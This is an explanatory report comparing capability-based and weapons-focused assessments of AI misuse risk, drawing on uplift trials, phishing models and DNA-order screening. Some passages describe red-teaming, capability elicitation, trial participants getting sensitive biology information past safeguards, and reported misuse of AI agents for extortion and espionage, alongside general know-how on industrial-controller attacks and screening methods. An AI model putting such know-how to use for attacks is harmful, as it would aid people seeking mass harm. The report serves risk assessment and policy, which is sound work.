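# Capability-based and weapons-focused approaches to assessing AI misuse risk

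## What do the two approaches assess?

AI misuse risk is the risk that people will deliberately use AI systems to do harm. Developers estimate it when they decide whether to release a system and with what safeguards, and governments estimate it when they decide what to regulate. They can take two broad approaches. In the capability-based approach, an assessor starts with what an AI system can do, or help a person do, and considers any harm that could result, such as a poisoning, a forged video or the shutdown of a water plant. In the weapons-focused approach, the assessor starts with particular weapons, usually chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) ones, and concentrates on who could get them and how to prevent that.

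Many assessors combine the two approaches. The distinction still matters because each approach covers different parts of a harmful act, so assessors can reach different verdicts on the same AI system depending on which one they use.

### The basic terms

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". By this definition, a fraudster who has a chatbot write a fake message from a victim's bank is misusing it, but a clinic whose chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose is not, because nobody intended harm. An AI system acting against its operator's wishes is a separate problem, called loss of control. Anderljung and Hazell admit that "harmful" is a value judgement, and they keep to cases that large numbers of people would recognise as harm.

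A capability is a task that a system can perform, together with how well and under what conditions it can do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with contributions from over 100 experts, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The study tested o3's ability to solve problems about laboratory work, so it doesn't establish whether a beginner could do that work in a laboratory with o3's help.

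A harm pathway is the sequence of steps from someone's intent to the harm, and each step can fail. A bank fraudster has to find a customer, get a message to them, obtain their password and move the money before anyone notices. A good spam filter stops the fraud at the second step. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) draws pathways of this kind from hazard to event to consequence. For CBRN, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats the capability as a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, because the same ability also serves medical research and may never hurt anyone.

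Uplift is how much an AI system raises a user's chance of success, or lowers their costs, compared with the best alternative. If novices complete a task 10% of the time with a search engine and 30% of the time with an AI system, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Researchers run trials to measure this difference, which depends heavily on the alternative used for comparison. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) uses open-source documents, search engines and commodity software as the baseline. But once a free AI model of similar ability is available online, that model is the best alternative, and a comparison with web search alone will overstate what a new system adds.

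Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. Uplift concerns one user, while marginal risk also depends on how many people use the system, how often they try and how much damage they do. A hacking tool that doubles an intruder's chance of success gives a large uplift, but if its developer lets only a dozen vetted testers use it, the marginal risk is close to zero.

A capability threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has thresholds for CBRN-related knowledge and abilities. In 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter safeguards, although testing had not definitively shown that the model had reached these thresholds. Bengio and colleagues report that the company could not rule out that further testing would show this.

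Finally, an input control restricts access to something needed for a harmful act. The export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention are a standard example. Anderljung and Hazell observe that much of this regime limits access to prohibited chemicals and their precursors (the substances used to make them), rather than to information about the chemicals' toxicity or production.

### Three meanings of "weapons-focused"

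People use the phrase for three different activities, and an argument against one of them may not touch the others.

The weapons-focused approach limits which harms an assessment covers, without restricting anyone's access to anything. A developer's staff test whether a model can help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon, but not whether it can help them shut down a pumping station or deceive an electorate. The approach appeals partly because the pathway to harm is fairly simple to describe. Chin classes CBRN harm as intentional and linear, with a malicious actor on a direct route to casualties.

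Governments can also restrict the materials, data or equipment that weapons need. Existing laws and institutions give them much more to build on here than they have for restricting computer attacks. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) compares the international rules for physical weapons technologies with those for information technologies. Nuclear fission has a non-proliferation treaty and a system of safeguards, and chemical weapons have a convention and an organisation to enforce it. Dumbacher finds confidence-building measures and non-binding constraints for offensive cyber operations, and no international controls for automation.

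The remaining meaning is to keep AI systems away from weapons that already exist. Such efforts usually target autonomous weapons, which, by the definition published in the policy magazine Issues in Science and Technology (2022), can attack objects and people without further human intervention once activated. In *limit intelligent weapons*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Lucas urges a global agreement not to build intelligent machines for killing people. Lucas mainly fears that the machines would turn on their owners, which is loss of control rather than misuse.

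In the thread beneath that post, the proposal was defended against critics by defining a weapon as any tool that could be used to mount an attack. A commenter correctly replied that a superior stock-trading algorithm would then count as a weapon. Under a definition that broad, a weapons-focused assessor has to examine everything a system can do, which is in effect the capability-based approach.

### Four conditions for deliberate harm

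Deliberate harm requires a willing actor, the skill and labour to carry out the plan, the necessary inputs, and people or equipment that the attack can reach and damage. If any of these is missing, the harm can't occur. Anderljung and Hazell base their "Misuse Chain" on a similar idea, that an actor has to combine AI capabilities with non-AI ones before any harm occurs. This also applies to misuse that doesn't involve weapons. For example, a propagandist with an excellent text generator still needs social media accounts that look authentic.

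The table shows how the two approaches usually treat each condition. "Weapons-focused" here means restricting inputs. It does not cover assessors who only limit their testing to listed weapons, because they examine skill, as capability-based assessors do, but for fewer harms.

| Condition | Capability-based approach | Weapons-focused approach |
|---|---|---|
| Willing actor | Takes as given, though each test assumes some type of attacker | Mostly takes as given; suppliers may vet buyers |
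| Skill and labour | Examines | Takes as given that some actors have them or will get them |
| Necessary inputs | Often takes as given; some developers weigh them | Examines |
| Exposed target | Usually takes as given; a cyber test provides one | Takes as given |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that every common method of testing for misuse encodes assumptions about the attacker. These assumptions matter more than they seem to, because a model that adds little for a trained virologist may add a great deal for a student, or the reverse. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether AI mainly helps experts work faster or lets novices attempt things they previously could not.

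Both approaches neglect the bottom row. Whether a target is exposed depends largely on people such as the staff of a water utility or a public health agency, who neither build AI systems nor sell dangerous materials.

AI can change more than an attacker's skill. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way of estimating risk that starts with attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then judge how much a given level of AI performance would change each part of the estimate. A companion paper on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), splits the risk into the number of actors, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack. In seven of its nine scenarios, current AI raised the total estimated risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the rise. The modellers advise against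 using their exact numbers for decisions, which is reasonable because the inputs are expert judgements. But the pattern is plausible, because an attacker can try more often when AI does some of the work, and easier attacks may draw in people who would otherwise not have tried.

### A biological weapon and a town's water

A group that wants to use a biological weapon already meets the condition of a willing actor. AI has most plainly begun to affect the skill condition, since general-purpose systems can now explain procedures and help with laboratory errors. The inputs the group needs are a pathogen or the means to make one, equipment, and somewhere to work. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues argue that acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and executing complex procedures remain serious obstacles for novices. Suppliers can make inputs harder to obtain, for instance by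 screening orders for synthetic DNA. The target condition is hard to remove, because a population is vulnerable to a new disease unless it has immunity, treatment or early warning.

However, executing complex procedures counts as skill rather than as an input. A person can have the right instructions and still fail for lack of practice, so even in this case materials are only part of what limits an attacker.

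Someone who wants to disrupt a town's water supply by computer could target its operational technology, the computers and controllers that direct physical processes such as the operation of pumps and valves. Some of these controllers are exposed to the open internet. In July 2026, the FBI and EPA warned in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that attackers had reached such devices remotely and changed their network addresses and passwords. Utilities in at least seven US states reported incidents, with effects including flooding and loss of pressure. The alert doesn't mention AI, so it provides evidence about the targets but not about what AI adds.

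The inputs for an attack like this are ordinary. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a related campaign in which the attackers installed the vendor's own configuration software on rented machines and opened a connection that the controllers accepted. An input control would have almost nothing to restrict except computers or the software that engineers need for their jobs.

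Skill matters more, and attackers need more of it to do more harm. Locking operators out of a controller takes little skill, but making a plant damage itself or harm its customers requires knowledge of the industrial process. Help Net Security calls this knowledge the scarce ingredient in attacks on industry. It gives the example of ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, which deleted itself because of a coding error before it could do anything. AI may be making skill less of a barrier. US agencies quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* warned that AI-generated scripts sharply cut the expertise and time an attacker needs to develop working tools against industrial controllers.

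The target condition matters a good deal for attacks on water systems, though it barely distinguishes one biological attack from another. A utility can take its controllers off the internet, and staff who can run the plant by hand can limit the damage. A coordinated attack on more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota forced one treatment plant offline for a few hours, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). The attack was widespread, but the disruption it caused fell far short of mass casualties.

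### How one AI system gets two rankings

Some invented numbers make the contrast easier to see. Suppose that an AI system raises an attacker's chance of having enough skill from 10% to 50% for a biological weapon, and from 20% to 60% for disrupting a water system. Suppose too that 2% of would-be biological attackers can obtain the inputs, and that half of all water systems are exposed. Treat the other conditions as met, and multiply:

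- Biological attack: 10% × 2% = 0.2% without the AI system, and 50% × 2% = 1% with it.
- Water attack: 20% × 50% = 10% without it, and 60% × 50% = 30% with it.

An assessor who compares ratios will rank the biological danger first, because the system raises the chance of a successful biological attack fivefold and that of a successful water attack threefold. An assessor who counts extra successful attacks will rank water first, because the system adds 20 per hundred attempts on water and fewer than one per hundred biological attempts. Considering damage can reverse the order again. With equal numbers of attempts, the system adds more expected harm through biology only if a biological attack does more than 25 times the damage of a water attack, which is easy to believe of a pathogen that spreads widely but much less so of a small release that doctors contain.

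If a government halved access to the biological inputs, from 2% to 1%, both biological figures would fall by half and the water figures would not change. An official who tracks inputs would conclude that the AI system had become much safer, while one who tracks capabilities would see that it could still do everything it could do before. Conversely, a system weak in biology but strong in industrial networks would pass an assessment limited to CBRN but would concern anyone who tested it more broadly.

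The multiplication treats the conditions as independent, but they may not be. Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems can offer guidance on overcoming regulatory obstacles as well as technical ones. If so, a rise in capability also raises the chance of obtaining the inputs, and the 2% would not stay constant.

### Where the approaches meet

In practice, many capability tests are weapons-focused in scope. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all define levels of capability that trigger safeguards, and the 2025 precautions that Bengio and colleagues describe concerned chemical and biological weapons. Testing covers more than these weapons, but it is still limited to listed harms. Chin reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes CBRN, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour in its area of consensus, and that the European Union's code of practice for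 general-purpose AI adds harmful manipulation. A developer can therefore use a capability-based method and still never test for an unlisted harm.

Capability-based assessors sometimes also consider the resources an attacker would need. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, under which staff may consider whether an attacker could get computers, restricted materials or laboratory facilities. Staff could therefore give a model with a worrying capability a lower risk rating because the materials are hard to obtain, but the rating's reliability would depend on how well those materials are controlled.

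Some input controls consider how an item will be used. Advanced chips and rented computing power are no more dangerous in themselves than electricity, so a list of forbidden items doesn't help much in deciding who should have them. Anderljung and Hazell describe calls for cloud companies to investigate whether the computing power they sell will aid human rights abuses. A company that did this would be controlling an input, but it would have to judge the customer's purpose and what the computing power would let the customer do.

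## How is an AI system's capacity for harm measured?

A capability assessment estimates how much an AI system would improve a particular attacker's chances of success. It has five steps, all of which can be illustrated with an ordinary fraud.

Suppose a fraudster who speaks no Danish wants to steal from the customers of a Danish bank. The assessor first specifies the actor and the harm pathway. The actor is one person with a laptop and a list of email addresses, who has to write a message, get it past the spam filters, lure customers to a fake login page and move their money. Second, the assessor identifies what stops this person today. The bank's checks on transfers might eventually stop the theft, but the fraudster rarely gets that far because the messages are in such bad Danish that almost nobody clicks. Third, the assessor tests whether the AI system removes this obstacle, perhaps by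 showing its messages to Danish volunteers. The assessor then compares the result with the best alternative, such as a free translation program, and finally estimates how much the risk has changed.

Assessors can easily neglect the second step, finding out what an attacker lacks, because it is simpler to test what a system does well. But an accurate test can still be irrelevant. If the fraudster already spoke Danish, the system's excellent Danish would add almost nothing, and the assessor should instead test whether the system can get a message past a filter.

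The final estimate multiplies three quantities:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. The likelihood depends on how often people try to cause harm and how often they succeed. If a fraudster sends 10,000 messages a month, one in 1,000 works and each success brings in €2,000, the expected harm is €20,000 a month. An AI system that lifts the success rate to three in 1,000 raises the expected harm to €60,000. If the time saved also lets the fraudster send 50,000 messages a month, the expected harm rises to €300,000.

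A capability test mainly helps estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, and only for the steps it covers. Testers can learn something about the number of attempts by recording how much time or money the system saves, but they can't predict from this how many new people will take up fraud. The harm per success depends mostly on factors outside the AI system, such as the bank's limit on transfers, although a system that picked out the richest customers would increase that harm.

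The formula also gives an average, which can hide how severe the worst outcome could be. A month of 150 small thefts and a one-in-a-million chance of losing €300 billion have the same expected harm, but a government could reasonably worry much more about the second.

### Where the evidence comes from

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts evidence about misuse into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. At the plausibility stage, researchers test whether a system can do the harmful thing at all, even once, usually through red-teaming, in which testers play the part of an attacker. At the performance stage, they use benchmarks and experiments to measure how well and how reliably the system does it, at what cost, and how much it improves on other methods. At the observed use stage, they look for people who are already misusing the system, using company monitoring,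 journalism and incident databases.

These stages inform different parts of the formula. A plausibility test shows only that the chance of success is above zero, while a performance test can quantify it. Observed use is the most direct evidence about attempts. None of the stages covers severity. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published a summary of the framework, leaves that to other research.

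Somebody must first decide which harms to investigate. Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking specialists, studying past incidents and reviewing lists of known risks, but they acknowledge that an assessment can only be as complete as the resulting list of harms.

Observed use can change an assessment quickly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recounts two cases that Anthropic reported. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. These cases are better evidence of what attackers do than any laboratory test. However, they become available only after the harm has begun, and they include only the attackers who were caught.

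The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second public draft (2025) sets seven objectives: identify potential misuse, plan for it, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the risk, reduce it before deployment, monitor for misuse, and disclose how the organisation manages the risk. The draft also covers marginal risk.

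NIST notes that AI may help with only some of the tasks that lead to a harm, and that existing controls on dangerous materials may affect the real-world risk much more than the model does.

According to the draft, the measurements are difficult because developers may lack the specialists, time or equipment to imitate a serious attacker, and because a fully realistic test can be too dangerous or unethical to run.

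### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they have to choose a safer task that requires similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

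The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. Participants received goals but no instructions, worked without human guidance, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

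The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three, as did five in the internet group.

| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Ratio (95% interval or P value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
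| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Core tasks, pooled model | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, pooled model | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The nine successes in the top row are too few to establish that AI doesn't help. The interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would otherwise be. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

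Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. Given the internet group's low success rate, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences between tasks and between people. This produced the estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.42 times as likely. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all, but the interval around the estimate includes 1, which would mean no effect. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Readers also can't multiply 1.42 by itself for each step of a weapons project, because the tasks depend on one another and the same model gives a ratio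 of only 1.32 for the core tasks.

The partial results are more favourable to AI. More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. On the DNA task, however, the AI models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which is plausible for skills that people learn by watching someone do them. Participants who used AI more heavily were no more successful at growing cells than those who used it less.

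The results suggest that models from mid-2025 gave beginners modest help. The average effect per task could still be a doubling, but one much above 2.6 times is unlikely.

The trial also left out parts of the pathway, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project, and its DNA task was simpler than it would be in practice. All the participants were beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

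There are good reasons not to apply these figures to the models of 2026. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology-specific systems make far fewer errors in analysing sequences, a task the AI group struggled with. They also expect beginners to get better at using AI, and warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The September review cites work in which current models accurately guided a user through recovering live poliovirus from commercially made DNA. There is still a large gap between accurate guidance and a beginner's success in the laboratory, and only another laboratory trial could show how much newer models have narrowed it.

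The gains are already much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) compared beginners with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The 4.16 figure measures accuracy and the 1.42 figure measures completed laboratory tasks, so they can't be compared exactly, but the difference fits the view that AI currently helps more with thinking than with hands-on work.

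### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

In Zhang's study, AI models working alone often did better than the beginners using them. The beginners were not getting the systems' best performance, and professional testers can have the same problem. A test result shows what a system did with certain instructions, tools and effort, and someone else may get better performance from the same system.

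Initial tests can miss some of an AI system's abilities, which Goldstein and Sastry call the capability elicitation problem. They cite research in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's performance, an effect nobody would have guessed from the model's design. Specialised software, further training or permission to retry after a mistake can also produce abilities that the initial tests missed.

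Testers can also miss a capability by chance. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of succeeding at a harmful task on each attempt, and testers try it 100 times. The probability that they see no successes is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. They might then report that the system can't do the task, even though an attacker who tried 1,000 times would succeed ten times on average.

A single success proves that a system can do a harmful task, but a system that fails repeatedly may still be capable of it. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by training the system to do the task. If it still fails, it is unlikely to succeed without that training. They can also add a safety margin by treating a system that comes close as if it had succeeded.

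However, the bound is on capability, not harm. NIST cautions that cheap early tests can suggest a dangerous ability that more realistic tests do not confirm. The mid-2025 models scored well on biology benchmarks, but beginners who used them still struggled in the laboratory. The same test can therefore lead an assessor to underestimate what a system can do and overestimate the damage that would follow.

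### From capability to acceptable risk

A developer that has measured a capability still has to decide what to do about it. It can set a capability threshold or a risk threshold. A risk threshold is a direct limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a regulator could require that an AI system not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing over €1 billion by more than one percentage point.

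Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Estimates of AI misuse are far too unreliable for limits this precise. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and recommend that companies decide how much risk is tolerable, work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and mostly use those capabilities as the trigger. They prefer risk thresholds in principle, because these address what people care about, but they worry that a company would have an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

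The Danish fraud shows how a limit on harm converts into a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator will tolerate €50,000 of expected harm a month. If the fraudster makes 10,000 attempts a month and gains €2,000 from each success, the limit corresponds to a success rate of 0.25%, so a system that raises the rate above this needs safeguards. But if AI also lets the fraudster send 50,000 messages a month, the same limit corresponds to a rate of 0.05%, which is lower than the fraudster's rate without any AI. A threshold of 0.25% would then allow €250,000 of expected harm a month, five times the regulator's limit.

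The choice of baseline can have a similar effect. Jackson and colleagues object that many company frameworks compare a new model with earlier AI systems instead of with a world without those systems. If each of ten successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points, no single increase looks alarming, but together they add 20 points. Comparing a model with the best current alternative is the right way to decide what its release adds, but someone also has to track the total increase across releases.

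### A phishing case, from evidence to estimate

Jackson and colleagues propose calculating risk with a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of linked variables and their probabilities. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. The analyst uses data or expert judgement to give each starting variable a probability, then specifies how likely each later variable is for every combination of the variables that affect it. A computer calculates the remaining probabilities and updates the whole network when there is new evidence.

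Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that appears to come from a trustworthy source. They start from a broad threshold, which a system crosses if it shifts attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope with. They divide those methods into six groups, take the group about deceiving people, and narrow it to phishing. They then identify measurable variables, including how credible a message is, what kind of attacker sends it, how often defences detect it and how quickly defenders adapt.

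They then gather evidence on these variables. In one experiment, 54% of recipients clicked on links in automated, personalised messages. The rate was about the same for messages written by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. An industry group counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, compared with about 275,000 in the same quarter of 2020. That increase is weak evidence about AI, because phishing was already profitable and the period includes more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

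Jackson and colleagues end the case with an illustrative network whose final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email, and they give no numerical estimate. They acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities.

A much smaller network can show how the calculation would go. Take the click rates of 54% and 12% from the experiment, and invent the rest: AI writes 40% of phishing messages, and an office's filter stops 90% of ordinary ones but only 80% of those by AI. The chance that a given phishing message leads to a click is then:

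- Without AI: 10% × 12% = 1.2%.
- With AI: (40% × 20% × 54%) + (60% × 10% × 12%) = about 5.0%.
- With AI, and a filter that stops 97.25% of AI-written messages: about 1.3%.

In this example, the better filter removes nearly all of the added risk, although the AI system is as capable as before. The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. If an employee has clicked and the office still has the weaker filter, the probability that AI wrote the message is 4.32 divided by 5.04, or about 86%.

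Analysts can also find out which assumptions matter most. With the weaker filter, the chance of a click rises from 1.2% if AI writes none of the messages to 10.8% if it writes all of them, so the answer depends heavily on the invented figure of 40%, which no test of the model could provide.

This openness about assumptions is the method's best feature, since a critic can replace the 40% and see how the result changes, but it doesn't improve the inputs. Jackson and colleagues warn that security companies may exaggerate threats to increase demand, that simple success-or-failure variables omit partial successes, and that a network goes out of date unless someone maintains it. Even an accurate probability would not determine how much risk society should accept.

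### Is safety a property of the model?

In the phishing example, the office's filter affected the outcome as much as the AI system did. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue more generally from cases like this that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Some researchers argue that a developer could only prevent a model from writing any phishing emails by stopping it from writing emails at all, because the text of a phishing email can be the same as that of an ordinary one. It may remind someone of a deadline and ask them to open an attachment, and the malicious part is in the attachment, which the model never receives. The researchers make a similar argument about biology, where most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, and about disinformation, which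 can consist of accurate summaries that someone later puts in a misleading context. They conclude that the main defences, such as email scanners, should be placed where attackers use a model's output.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use. On this view, ruling out either kind altogether is unhelpful, and choosing between them takes skill in each case.

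The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first listed sexual images of non-consenting adults as another exception, but withdrew the example after a reader noted that a model can't tell whether someone consented. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because the loss to legitimate users is tolerable.

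That concession weakens the practical half of their argument. If a blanket refusal can be worthwhile without any knowledge of the context, the case for refusing depends on how much legitimate use it would prevent for each capability. Refusing to write emails would make a model nearly useless, but refusing a narrow set of requests about dangerous viruses would inconvenience fairly few researchers, and a developer could check their credentials and give them access.

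Developers also have options besides refusal. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish restrictions on the data a model learns from, changes to the model itself, and guardrails around the finished system. If a developer leaves specialised virology out of the training data, the resulting gap in knowledge stays with the model wherever anyone runs it, though a determined user might fill it with further training. A guardrail on a company's website doesn't restrict people who download the model and run it themselves.

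Evidence published since 2024 partly supports each side. Narayanan and Kapoor said the practical work would be the hard part for a bioterrorist, and beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial found it very hard, with or without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor were also right to doubt safeguards, since 89.6% of participants in Zhang's study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite them. But they understated what AI adds when they said such information is readily available online. Zhang's comparison group also had internet access but was about a quarter as accurate as the group with AI.

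Their objection shows that a capability test alone can't establish whether a model is safe, but it does much less to discredit the tests themselves. An assessor can test whether a system writes convincing Danish without knowing who will use it, then combine the result with separate evidence about fraudsters, filters and banks.

Narayanan and Kapoor want red-teaming to continue for much the same reason, because it gives early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead it, because a developer that builds the most effective attack it can may have to admit that it is releasing a dangerous product. Goldstein and Sastry see the same conflict of interest, but they note that employees often know best how to draw out a model's abilities, and that outside testers may have to sign confidentiality agreements that discourage them from speaking publicly. One arrangement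 they discuss is having an independent body, such as a government institute, oversee the outside testers and make sure their findings become public when necessary.

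## How well do restrictions on weapons materials and other dangerous inputs work?

An input control can stop someone who has the intention and skill to do harm, as long as it denies them something they need. That makes input controls more attractive as AI systems give more people the skill. In May 2026, over 120 people, including AI experts, biosecurity experts and parliamentarians, asked Australia's agriculture minister to block imports of synthetic DNA from companies that don't screen their orders. In their letter, quoted in EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026), they argue that rare expertise used to be the main obstacle to making a biological weapon from synthetic DNA but no longer is. That probably goes too far, given how few beginners succeeded with AI's help in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. But their case for controlling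 imports still holds, because even someone with excellent AI guidance needs physical materials.

### Four tests for an input control

Whether a control works depends mostly on four properties of the input. It should be necessary, so that an attacker who can't get it has no easy alternative. It should be scarce, because refusing to sell it achieves nothing if the attacker already has it or can make it at home. It should be recognisable, so that a seller or customs officer can tell it from harmless items. It should also have few suppliers.

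The number of suppliers matters because an attacker needs only one of them to make a mistake. Suppose each supplier has a 95% chance of refusing a dangerous order, and an attacker tries all of them. The chance that they all refuse is about 86% with three suppliers (0.95^3) but only about 8% with 50 (0.95^50). This calculation assumes that suppliers fail independently and that nobody reports a refused order. If the first supplier to refuse calls the police, the attacker may be stopped before trying another, so a duty to report can partly offset the risk of having many suppliers.

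Fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon, comes closest to passing all four tests. No nuclear explosive works without it, and making it takes large industrial plants that are hard to hide. Inspectors can weigh it and compare the totals with a plant's records. Most of it belongs to governments or companies they license. A state with enough money and patience can still build its own plants, so restricting fissile material works much better against terrorist groups than against governments.

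Restrictions work less well for chemical precursors. Many have large civilian uses, so governments can't simply ban them, and a control list covers only the compounds that somebody thought to include. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, cite research on AI drug-discovery systems that could generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of them not on existing watchlists. A chemist would still have to make these compounds, perhaps from precursors that governments already control.

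| Input | Necessary? | Scarce? | Recognisable? | Few suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes, for any nuclear explosive | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly governments and licensed companies |
| Synthetic DNA | For some biological weapons | No, laboratories order it routinely | Partly, if it resembles a known threat | No, many companies sell it and some laboratories make their own |
| Chemical precursors | Yes, but different weapons need different ones | Some are; others are common industrial chemicals | Yes, if listed | Depends on the chemical |
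| Hazardous training data | Partly, since a model can also get information from its user or a search | No, much of it is public | Partly, because it overlaps with ordinary science | No, though each developer controls its own training set |
| Advanced chips | For training the largest models, but not for many specialised ones | Yes | Yes, though their eventual use is not | Yes |

### How a DNA company checks an order

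Biologists order DNA by sending a company a file containing the sequence of chemical letters they want. The company builds the molecule and posts it to them. Some laboratories also own benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA on site.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how a DNA supplier usually checks orders. The company compares each order with sequences associated with pathogens, toxins and other biological risks. If it finds a worrying match, its staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

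Staff have to do this second check because dangerous orders are so rare. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, ten of them from people who mean harm, and its software flags nine of those ten along with 1% of the innocent orders. Staff then have to find the nine dangerous orders among about 1,000 legitimate ones, some of them from vaccine researchers with good reasons for wanting a dangerous-looking sequence. Better software could reduce the number of false alarms, but it couldn't establish what a customer intends.

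Screening costs money and delays orders, but the industry began doing it voluntarily. Leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Gammack calls the result largely an honour system, in which a provider that skips the checks may win the order. Responsible companies therefore have a commercial reason, as well as a public-spirited one, to ask for a law that binds their competitors.

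Until October 2026, the US government's framework defined a dangerous sequence mainly by its resemblance to sequences from organisms and toxins on federal control lists. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a company looked for the known sequence that best matched the order. If that match came from a listed organism or toxin, the company had to treat the order as a "sequence of concern", unless an identical sequence also occurred in something unregulated. Companies checked the order in windows of 200 letters, which helps a dangerous stretch stand out from the harmless DNA around it.

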